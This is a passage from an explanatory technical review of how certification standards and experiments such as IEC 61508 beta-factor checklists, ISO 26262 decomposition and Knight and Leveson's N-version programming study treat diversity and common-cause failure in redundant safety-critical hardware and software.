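DO-254, the electronic hardware counterpart of DO-178C, lets an applicant avoid qualifying a design tool by verifying its output through "an independent means", but barely describes what counts as independent. According to Siemens (2023), which sells such tools, project teams have cited this provision over the years, "often without sufficient evidence". EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) added objectives to clarify the provision.

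### Checking a proof instead of repeating the work

A checker can also be much simpler than the tool it checks. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a 2014–2016 study led by the avionics company Rockwell Collins with the University of Iowa. The researchers worked with Kind 2, a model checker, which tries to prove that a design always has a required property. Model checkers are complex, and few developers had ever qualified one.

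In one case study, researchers prepared a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2 itself. In another, which Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues describe in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Kind 2 produced a proof certificate, a detailed record of its proof, and a small separate program verified it. The applicant could then qualify the small program instead of Kind 2. The researchers showed that this was feasible, but the study did not involve approval for a real aircraft.

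This is an unusually strong form of D.7's "dissimilar technical approach". The proof checker only confirms that each step of the proof follows, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake Kind 2 made while searching for the proof. If a bug in Kind 2 produced a bad proof, the checker would accept it only if the checker also had a bug.

This protection covers only what the certificates check. Kind 2 first translates the design into an internal form, and a mistake in that translation could result in a proof about the wrong design. *Proof Certificates*, part of Kind 2's documentation, therefore describes two certificates, one for the proof and one for the translation. To check the translation, the tool's designers compared it with one from JKind, another model checker, so this step still depends on the two tools not making the same mistake. Neither certificate would reveal that an engineer had asked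 Kind 2 to prove the wrong property.

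## How do functional-safety standards turn diversity into numbers?

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, lets an engineer estimate what fraction of failures in a two-channel system will affect both channels. The engineer scores a checklist about how the channels differ and how people design, test and maintain them, then uses the total to look up the fraction in a table. The standard uses a checklist because nobody can run enough tests to measure a very low rate of joint failure before the equipment enters service. Neither aviation's lower assurance levels nor the NRC's diversity score produces such a fraction.

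The fraction applies only to hardware. For software, the functional-safety standards recommend certain kinds of diversity and limit how much an engineer can raise the claimed integrity level by using two independent channels.

### The beta factor

The beta factor is the fraction of a channel's failures assumed to strike the other channel as well. The nuclear industry began using it in the mid-1970s, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. If each of two channels fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about:

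P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers failures from shared causes. The second applies the product formula to the remaining failures, which the model treats as independent.

Suppose each channel has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, meaning it fails to act one in every 1,000 times it is needed, and beta is 1 per cent. The shared term is 0.00001 and the independent term is 0.00000098, so both channels fail on about 11 in a million demands. Shared causes account for 91 per cent of these joint failures.

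| Beta | Joint failures per million demands | Improvement over one channel | Proportion from shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6 | 167 times | 83% |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times | 91% |
| 2% | 21 | 48 times | 95% |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times | 98% |
| 10% | 101 | 10 times | 99% |

The second channel can improve reliability by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 100 when β is 1 per cent. A third channel would remove nearly all the independent joint failures but still leave 10 failures per million demands. Better components would help, because the shared term shrinks along with p.

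Changing the way the channels vote doesn't affect the shared term either. Rausand and Lundteigen show this for equipment that can fail unnoticed between periodic tests. If the failure rate is λ and the time between tests is τ, the average probability of failure on demand is:

- either of two channels can act: ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2
- two of three channels must act: ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ / 2

With λτ = 0.002 and beta at 1 per cent, these come to about 11 and 14 failures per million demands, and the shared term contributes 10 in each case. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, so it is pessimistic about causes that would affect only two of three.

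### Scoring a pair of channels

The checklist is in Annex D of Part 6 of IEC 61508. The current edition, from 2010, labels the annex "informative", meaning that engineers don't have to use it. The points below are from IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition. The current checklist has the same eight groups but 37 questions instead of 39, and some of the points may have changed.

An engineer scores the sensors, the logic system (the computers or relays that decide whether to act) and the actuators separately. For the logic system, the most points available add up to 100 if the engineer counts only one of any answers that exclude each other:

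| Group | Most points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 10 | Channels in separate cabinets |
| Diversity and redundancy | 20 | Channels that use different technologies |
| Complexity, design and experience | 10 | Over five years' use of the same hardware in similar conditions |
| Assessment and analysis | 10 | Design reviews that consider common-cause failures |
| Procedures | 10 | Staggered maintenance of the channels |
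| Competence and training | 10 | Designers trained to understand common-cause failures |
| Environmental control | 10 | Restricted access to the equipment |
| Environmental testing | 20 | Tests for heat, vibration and electrical interference |

Within the diversity group, the most points, 7, go to channels that use different electrical technologies, such as a programmable controller in one and relays in the other. Two electronic channels earn 5 points if only one is programmable. Self-tests earn 4.5 points if they use a different technology from the hardware they test, or 3 if they use the same technology. Having different people maintain each channel at different times earns 2.5 points.

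Separating people during development earns much less. Two channels get 2 points if different designers worked on them without communicating, and another 1.5 if different people tested them with different methods before they entered service. Training the maintenance staff to understand common-cause failures earns 5 points, more than both together.

Sensors that use different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature, earn 7.5 points. Different electrical designs or manufacturers earn 5.5, but manufacturers don't count as different if they relabel the same product, the practice Preckshot warned about.

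The points for each answer go into two columns, X and Y. Column X holds the points for features that become more useful when the system tests itself often. For example, if a shared cooling fan stops, the two channels will probably overheat at different rates, and the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. A self-test that runs every minute could find the first failure and shut the plant down before the second channel fails. Diversity and separation tend to lengthen this delay, so much of their credit goes in column X.

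The engineer then calculates two scores, one for failures the self-tests can't detect and one for those they can:

- S = X + Y
- S_D = X × (Z + 1) + Y

Z runs from 0 to 2, reaching 2 for a logic system whose self-tests cover at least 99 per cent of faults and repeat in less than a minute. The engineer can claim a value above zero only if the system or its operators will respond before the other channel can fail. IEC notes that process plants can seldom shut down that quickly, and when they cannot, self-testing does not reduce beta.

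| Score | Under 45 | 45 to 70 | 70 to 120 | 120 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta for the logic system | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Beta for sensors or actuators | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

IEC's worked example compares a diverse pair of channels with an identical pair. The diverse pair's diversity points match "yes" answers to five questions: whether the channels use different electrical technologies, whether their self-tests use a different technology from the hardware, and whether different people designed, tested and maintained each channel. The identical pair gets diversity points only for basic self-tests. Both pairs get half the available points in the other seven groups.

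| | Diverse pair | Identical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity points (X + Y) | 14.5 + 3 | 2 + 1 |
| Other points (X + Y) | 19 + 22.5 | 19 + 22.5 |
| S | 59 | 44.5 |
| Beta for undetected failures | 2% | 5% |
| S_D with the best self-tests | 126 | 86.5 |
| Beta for detected failures | 0.5% | 1% |

If each channel fails undetected on one demand in 1,000, the diverse pair fails on 21 demands in a million and the identical pair on 51, about 2.4 times as many.

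Much of this difference depends on where the bands begin. The identical pair misses the 2 per cent band by half a point, and the draft's table lists 2 per cent for that score in one place and 5 per cent in another. Rausand and Lundteigen also object that improving one or two answers usually leaves beta unchanged, so the checklist gives designers little reason to make small improvements.

Identical channels can also score better than diverse ones. A pair with no difference in technology or designers could still score 80 points from the other seven groups, plus a few for self-tests and maintenance. Its beta would be 1 per cent, half the figure for the diverse pair in the example. That ranking might be right for hardware, where heat, damp and poor maintenance cause many shared failures.

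### Where the points come from

IEC states that it knew of no data on common-cause hardware failures for calibrating the method, so the tables are "based on engineering judgement". Rausand and Lundteigen call the scores somewhat arbitrary and unexplained, and say some of the questions are ambiguous even for designers. They add that some industries avoid diversity because it makes equipment more complex and maintenance errors more likely.

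Other checklists use different weights. *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, in *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, gives up to 125 points for pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one, but up to 160 for putting the channels in separate rooms or buildings. It also lets an engineer award partial points for a measure, whereas IEC's checklist allows only yes or no.

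ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard, has a simpler list worth 100 points, with a pass mark of 65, according to ReeR Safety's *CCF evaluation for redundant architectures*. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* lists 20 points for diversity and 15 for separation, so two identical channels can pass with up to 80 points.

The best check on these figures comes from Norway's oil and gas industry. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. They looked for dangerous failures that the equipment had not detected itself and identified those that shared a cause.

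| Equipment | Undetected dangerous failures | Those with a shared cause | Suggested beta | Beta in the industry's 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
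| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

All seven suggested values are higher than 10 per cent, the worst value an engineer can get from IEC's table for sensors and actuators. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. The suggested values are lower than the raw proportions, presumably because a cause that affects several valves on an installation need not affect both valves in a particular pair.

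The results varied greatly between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment. The study's totals suggest that beta is too low overall, but they don't separate diverse from identical equipment, so they don't show whether 7 points is the right credit for using a different technology.

A checklist may also focus on the wrong causes for a particular industry. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, compared IEC's list with past railway events and found that operational factors contributed most to common-cause failure, whereas the standard emphasises design. Railway standards require engineers to consider these failures but do not prescribe how to quantify them, so companies such as the train manufacturer Alstom use IEC's method.

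In the earlier *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) argued that nobody can sensibly add questions to IEC's list without knowing how the points were chosen. They proposed a different scoring method with 33 more questions, one of which asks whether the channels run separately developed software. The method caps beta at 10, 20 or 30 per cent, depending on a judgement about the company's safety culture.

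### Why the method excludes software

IEC limits the method to hardware because beta multiplies a rate of random hardware failure, which does not reflect the complexity of the software. It considers systematic failures impracticable to model and warns engineers not to treat the result as an overall failure rate that includes software. The development measures in Part 3 of the standard are supposed to reduce software common-cause failures to an acceptable level instead. If an engineer calculates 11 failures per million demands for two computers running the same program, that figure therefore excludes failures caused by faults in the program.

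Idaho National Laboratory has tried to extend the approach to software in reactors. In *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adapted a checklist that Humphreys published in 1987, which is also the basis of IEC's method. An analyst grades a group of programs on eight factors, from A (poorly defended) to E (well defended). Each grade is worth a number of points, and beta is the total divided by 100,000.

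Humphreys' checklist gives a beta of at most 30 per cent. Bao and colleagues widened the range to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, because identical programs may share nearly all their faults. They gave the most weight to redundancy and diversity and to how similar the programs' inputs are. Each is worth 23,976 points at grade A, 759 at C and 24 at E.

Suppose two programs get a C on the other six factors, which adds 1,643 points. If the programs are identical and read the same inputs, they get an A on both main factors, and beta is about 50 per cent. If they get an E on both, beta is about 1.7 per cent. Two judgements therefore change the estimate by a factor of 29. The points for these grades come from adjusting an expert checklist, not from counting joint software failures.

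Bao and colleagues found a further problem when the programs are not equally reliable, because it is unclear which failure probability beta should multiply. For example, if program A fails on one demand in 10,000, program B on one in 100, and beta is 10 per cent, there are three possible answers:

- The larger probability gives one joint failure in 1,000 demands, which is impossible because A fails only once in 10,000.
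- The smaller probability gives one joint failure in 100,000 demands.
- The geometric mean of the two gives one in 10,000, which implies that B fails every time A does.

They therefore replaced beta for diverse programs. In their new method, the analyst first estimates the probability that errors in what the programs share, such as their requirements, will make them fail together. This estimate comes from a model of software development that draws on methods for predicting human error. The analyst then multiplies the probability by a factor for outside defences such as testing, training and different inputs. Diversity is no longer one of the graded factors, because it already affects the first estimate.

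They applied this to a reactor trip system with four divisions, two running one program and two running another. Each processor belongs to several groups that could fail together: the processors in its own division, those in the two divisions running its program, and those in all four. Using two programs reduces what all four divisions share, but the two divisions running the same program still have that program in common.

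This kind of estimate could support the NRC's risk-informed route, which lets applicants assume a probability below 1 for a common-cause failure if they can justify the figure. Bao and colleagues caution that their analyses demonstrate the method with limited design information and test data and do not evaluate a real system.

### Credit by integrity level

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each step up makes the target failure rate ten times lower. For systematic faults, the standard uses a scale instead of a probability. Each element has a systematic capability from 1 to 4, which expresses how much confidence its development gives that it is free of dangerous design faults. A function at SIL 3 normally needs elements with a systematic capability of 3.

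Part 2 of the 2010 edition allows an exception when the function fails only if two elements both contain a fault. An engineer may then treat two elements of capability 2 as a combination of capability 3, provided that an analysis of common-cause failures shows they are sufficiently independent. The engineer can use this rule only once, so four elements of capability 2 cannot reach capability 4.

The limit is more cautious than the product formula. If two independent channels each fail on one demand in 100, they would fail together on one in 10,000. That is an improvement of two steps, but the rule allows only one. The comparison is rough because systematic capability is not a failure probability.

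Part 3 of the standard recommends software techniques according to the integrity level. The 2010 edition includes three kinds of diversity among its alternatives for handling faults:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diverse monitor on a separate computer | – | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Two programs written from the same requirements | – | – | – | Recommended |
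| Two programs with different functions and requirements | – | – | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A developer who does not use a highly recommended technique must explain why. Separate programs that share the same requirements get the weakest recommendation. This is consistent with the aviation authorities' view that only different functions protect against a mistake in the requirements.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, allows more credit. It has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Under a procedure called decomposition, engineers can split an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements rated C and A, B and B, or D and ordinary quality management. Two elements at B can together meet a requirement two levels higher, and engineers may decompose a requirement more than once.

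Each element must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself. Engineers must also analyse dependent failures, which share a cause or spread from one element to the other. Typical sources include shared power supplies, input data and development tools. Duplicating a device or program generally doesn't justify a lower level, because both copies contain the same systematic faults. Decomposition doesn't change the numerical targets for random hardware failures.

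The 2011 edition of the railway software standard EN 50128 recommends diverse programming at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. But only one of its two approved combinations of techniques for the highest levels includes diverse programming. A railway supplier can therefore develop SIL 4 software as a single program if it uses the other combination, which includes codes that detect corrupted data. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023.

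### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is close to finishing a new edition of the whole standard. National committees received the first full draft in October 2022, when Ladkin predicted that some of the changes would make people very unhappy (*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, 2022). A draft for voting followed in 2025, and the vote on the final text of Part 2 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The 2010 edition remains current until then.

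The changes IEC (2026) lists for the software part include extended rules for reusing existing software at systematic capability 3 and 4, clearer requirements for formal methods and new requirements for support tools. The list does not mention a change to the credit for diverse software. Part 6, which contains the beta-factor checklist, also has a 2025 draft, recorded as a German draft standard in DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

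### Limits on what one system can claim

Another way to control the credit is to limit the reliability an applicant can claim, as British nuclear regulators do. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's safety assessment principles generally do not accept a claim that common-cause failure will defeat a redundant system less than once in 100,000 demands. The regulator considers that the best figure the evidence could reasonably support for a simple system, and may expect one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 for a complex or novel one. The European regulators' common position on software similarly advises extreme caution about any claim that a single computer-based system will fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

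Frequent events can require a second, diverse system. The target for the computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B was one failure in 10,000 demands. Suppose that a fault occurs once a year and that the safety case can accept an unprotected fault only once in ten million years. The primary system alone would leave one unprotected fault every 10,000 years, so the secondary system must fail on no more than one in 1,000 of the faults the primary system misses. If the fault occurred only once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone would be enough, which helps to explain why the secondary system mainly covers frequent events.

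The limit prevents an applicant from claiming too much for either system alone, but the calculation for the pair still multiplies two probabilities. If the secondary system failed in one in ten cases where the primary system failed, instead of one in 1,000, an unprotected fault would occur once in 100,000 years, a hundred times as often as the safety case allows.

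## Do systems built by separate teams fail independently?

In experiments, programs written by separate teams from the same specification fail on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the best-known experiment, the average pair failed together about 36 times as often as independence would predict, though it was still about 54 times as reliable as a single program. Using diverse channels can therefore improve reliability, but multiplying their failure probabilities overstates the improvement.

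Most of the evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a voter picks the majority answer. Avizienis and Chen proposed this in 1977, hoping that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

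Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid passing on extra information in conversation. They took the specification from an earlier experiment and rewrote it to remove the ambiguities that experiment had exposed.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct answers. The finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, which differed for each program because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a trusted "gold" program. They counted a case as a failure if the program crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong.

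Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 in all were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, and the average number of failures was about 700.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson assumed that each program had its own fixed probability of failing on a case, p₁ to p₂₇, and that the failures were unrelated. The probability that no program fails on a case is then:

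P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one fails is:

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

If the systems fail independently, two or more fail on the same test with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 127 such cases in a million, but there were 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

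| Programs that failed on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Comparing 1,255 with 127 understates the dependence, because it counts a case on which eight programs failed the same as a case on which two failed. The 27 programs form 351 pairs. On the published counts, the average pair failed together on 13 cases in a million, while the product formula predicts 0.36, so the dependency factor D is about 36.

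One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 cases, compared with about two expected if they had failed independently, so a shared teacher or campus does not explain the result.

### The mistakes the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Some of the others were ordinary mistakes. For example, one programmer used the wrong array index, which caused 1,297 failures.

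The shared faults were usually more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees.

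Programs that contained the same mistake did not always fail on the same cases. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but it made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every case where the second did.

Different mistakes could also make programs fail on the same cases. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson reported that many of the faults behind the programs' joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. A certifier therefore can't judge whether two channels fail independently by comparing lists of their faults.

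Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation for the shared faults, that compilers and tests catch most random slips and leave behind the mistakes that many people are likely to make. They do not blame the specification. Specification mistakes followed a similar pattern in an experiment on reactor protection software that Bishop reviews. These mistakes accounted for 12 of the 104 faults that researchers found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

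### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticised the experiment in a series of papers and talks. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their result.

The critics mainly objected that the students had not followed a rigorous process. They argued that a disciplined version of N-version programming would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

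Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not published how often the programs failed together, so nobody could compare the two results. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which the teams used a method close to UCLA's. The NASA researchers, who included Kelly, also rejected independence. The NASA result is Knight and Leveson's best answer because it addresses the claim that a better process would have changed the conclusion.

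Several other objections concerned how realistic the experiment was:

- Quality: The critics called the programming casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered that students also tested their own programs, which failed on 0.07 per cent of cases on average. In an earlier experiment by Kelly, the average was 27 per cent, though his test cases may have been unusually difficult.
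- Size: The Virginia and Irvine specification was six pages long, and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson considered both programs small. They argued that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the UCLA programs more alike.
- Isolation: The critics saw no strict rules to keep the programmers apart. Knight and Leveson replied that their rules were the same as UCLA's, and that some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart.
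- Experience: All these experiments used students. Knight and Leveson agreed that professionals might produce different results, but not necessarily fewer joint failures. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and his or her program shared failures with that of a student who had none.

Joseph also objected to counting a joint failure whenever most of the programs were wrong. If their wrong answers differ, the voter finds no majority and does not pass on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson responded that a system that gives no answer has failed. Which view is right depends on the equipment. A Swedish railway system with two programs turns its signals red if they disagree, which is safe, but an aircraft's flight controls can't just stop. If a channel only decides whether to trip a reactor, it has two possible outputs, so two channels that are both wrong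 must agree.

The critics had good reasons to doubt that the same amount of dependence would appear elsewhere. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and said that N-version programming might still be useful. But the critics did not produce a set of programs that had passed a test for independence.

### How much the extra programs helped

Researchers have also measured how much more reliable a group of three voting programs is than a single program. The group fails when at least two of its programs fail.

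| Experiment | Accepted programs | Average gain from using three |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, missile launch | 27 | About 19 times |
| NASA, inertial guidance | 20 | 4 times |
| University of Iowa and Rockwell, flight control | 12 | 13 times, or 58 times if the voter also corrects errors |

The first gain comes from the published failure counts, and the other two come from Bishop's review. The NASA figure is disputed. Knight and Leveson's reply gives failure rates of 0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for three, which implies a 30-fold gain. Bishop calls the lower figure a statistically unbiased estimate and cites a paper published after the reply, so the lower figure is probably safer.

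Individual groups vary widely around these averages. Depending on the operating mode, 60 to 80 per cent of the possible groups of three NASA programs masked every failure, but a tenth of the groups reduced the failure rate by 20 per cent or less. A manufacturer builds only one group and can't easily tell beforehand how well it will mask failures.

The Iowa and Rockwell programs did better mainly because they had fewer faults and fewer of those faults were shared by several programs. The organisers sent all the teams every correction to the specification and checked that each team had acted on it. The teams asked an average of 11 questions each, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment. After a second round of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a clearer specification and better testing, which would also help a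 single program.

Separate teams can also find mistakes by comparing their programs during testing. In one project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software for a simple reactor protection system. All the faults in their finished programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five of the faults appeared in only one program because the teams interpreted it differently, so comparing the programs could expose them. Two faults appeared in two programs.

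### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a general proof that hard inputs make separately written programs fail together.

Imagine all the programs that teams might write from a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program chosen at random from this collection fails on x. If two teams work entirely separately, their failures on that particular input are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all the inputs that the system will meet:

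mean joint failure = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

mean joint failure = (mean failure)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the product formula's prediction. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Under these assumptions, separately developed systems can't on average do better than systems that fail independently, and they almost always do worse.

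For example, a program might have a 0.001 chance of failing on each easy input and a 0.1 chance of failing on each hard one, with easy inputs making up 99 per cent of the total.

| Inputs | Share | Contribution to one program's failures | Contribution to joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 | 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.00000099 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00100 | 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00010000 |
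| All | 100% | 0.00199 | 0.000101 |

If the programs failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of 0.00199², or about 0.000004. The actual rate is about 25 times as high. The hard inputs cause half of a single program's failures but 99 per cent of the joint failures. A second program is still useful, since it correctly handles about 19 in 20 of the inputs the first fails on.

Better development can make failures more dependent. Suppose extra testing removes every failure on the easy inputs and none on the hard ones. Each program's failure rate falls by half, to 0.001, but the joint rate hardly changes. D rises from about 25 to 100, and adding a second program reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 10 instead of 20. This may help explain the result of a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla, which Ashmore and colleagues summarise. The study examined over 36,000 programs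 submitted to a programming website and found that using several versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable. The programmers were hobbyists, so the result may not apply to safety-critical software.

Inputs can differ in difficulty because of the structure of the task, as well as because people find some problems harder. Bishop and his colleagues found an example in the reactor protection programs, which combined several conditions with a logical OR, so the result was true if any condition was true. If one condition was wrongly false, the error affected the output only when all the others were false.

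Suppose that this happens with probability P₀ and that the two programs make internal errors independently, at rates a and b. Then:

- program A fails visibly at the rate a × P₀, and program B at b × P₀
- both fail visibly at the rate a × b × P₀
- D = (a × b × P₀) / (a × P₀ × b × P₀) = 1/P₀

If the other conditions are all false on one input in 50, D is 50, even though the errors inside the programs are unrelated. Knight and Leveson's missile specification contains many ORs. Bishop estimates that they could produce a D of 10 to 100, a range that includes the 36 from the published counts, and suggests that the program may be close to a worst case. This is a better reason for caution about the experiment than most the critics gave. However, the NASA program offered little opportunity for such masking, and its versions still failed together.

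### Making the difficulties differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams develop their programs in the same way and so find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modelling of Coincident Failures in Multi-Version Software*, allowed the teams to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes:

mean joint failure = (mean failure of A) × (mean failure of B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

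Covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative, and D is below 1, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Continuing the example, suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard for each method, but not necessarily the same 1 per cent.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million inputs | D |
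|---|---|---|
| All | 101 | 25 |
| Half | 52 | 13 |
| A tenth | 13 | 3.2 |
| None | 3 | 0.75 |

If the inputs that are hard for one system are not hard for the other, the two fail together less often than the product of their separate failure rates predicts. But a small overlap is enough to make them fail together more often than predicted. To credit the pair with independence, a certifier would have to know that the systems shared almost none of their hard inputs, which are the inputs developers understand least.

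The model provides a good argument for using different methods. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, 2 × θ_A × θ_B is never more than θ_A² + θ_B². On average, a mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of two pairs that each use a single method. If an engineer has no reason to prefer one method, mixing them is the better choice. If one method is much worse, a pair that uses only the better method may be more reliable.

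Negative dependence can occur in practice. Bishop and his colleagues found that some pairs of faults in the reactor protection programs failed together much less often than independence predicts. In one unplanned case, a faulty function in one program wrongly produced only 1s, while the corresponding function in the other wrongly produced only 0s, so they could never both be wrong on the same input.

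### Which development decisions help?

The British nuclear industry funded a long study, the Diverse Software Project (DISPO), of how to produce such differences deliberately. It began in 1996, mainly to study protection systems with two software channels, either of which could shut the plant down. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) summarised the advice the project could support.

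Researchers led by the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London call a choice such as using separate teams or different languages a diversity-seeking decision. A manager controls only this decision. To get the result a safety engineer wants, the decision has to make the developers' mistakes different, those mistakes have to cause different faults, and the faults have to cause failures on different demands. The Centre used reasoning and an experiment to show that a decision can make the faults more diverse without necessarily making the pair of systems more reliable.

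Littlewood and Strigini do not rank the decisions by measured effect. There are too many possible combinations to test, and a result from one project might not hold for the next. They describe their recommendations as informed opinion:

- Keep the development teams separate. This is the basic step, because people make some of their mistakes at random.
- Add further differences that are cheap, have a plausible benefit and have no obvious disadvantages. A difference could in theory make things worse, but it is reasonable to assume that it won't unless there is evidence that it does.
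- Give priority to mistakes early in development, such as those in requirements and algorithms. Different functions are the best defence against these, and writing one program in C and the other in assembly language would do much less.
- Do not neglect the later stages. Developers have little control over the processors, compilers and operating systems they buy, and different functions may not protect against a bug in a shared processor.
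- Check that the channels have not acquired something in common during implementation.

If two teams already face very different problems, adding another difference may not help, or may force one team to use an inferior or unfamiliar technique. According to the NRC's 2010 diversity report, the DISPO researchers also found that letting teams share what they know about flaws in the requirements can make the system more reliable, even though it makes the teams less independent. This finding would have been relevant to Boeing's 7J7 teams, which had many questions about the requirements.

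The DISPO researchers concluded that nobody could defend a claim that channels fail independently, even channels with different functions, but they still considered forced differences beneficial. Strigini, in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, writes that all the empirical evidence shows diversity gives some protection against common-cause failure, but that the usual advice to make channels "as diverse as possible" is insufficient for most practical decisions. The research therefore supports many items on the industrial checklists, but not the number of points assigned to each.

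Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between two channels that do the same job and a channel that only checks another. Because a checker performs a different function, it may avoid some of the difficulties of making two full versions diverse. Its designers can also make it stricter if they accept more false alarms.

### A second channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their argument applies to systems in which either of two channels can put the system into a safe state. Channel A is complex and probably contains faults, while channel B is simple enough to have a reasonable chance of containing none.

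They do not ask how often B fails. They ask how likely it is that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that could make it fail on some demand. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the system fails no more often than A fails while B is imperfect.
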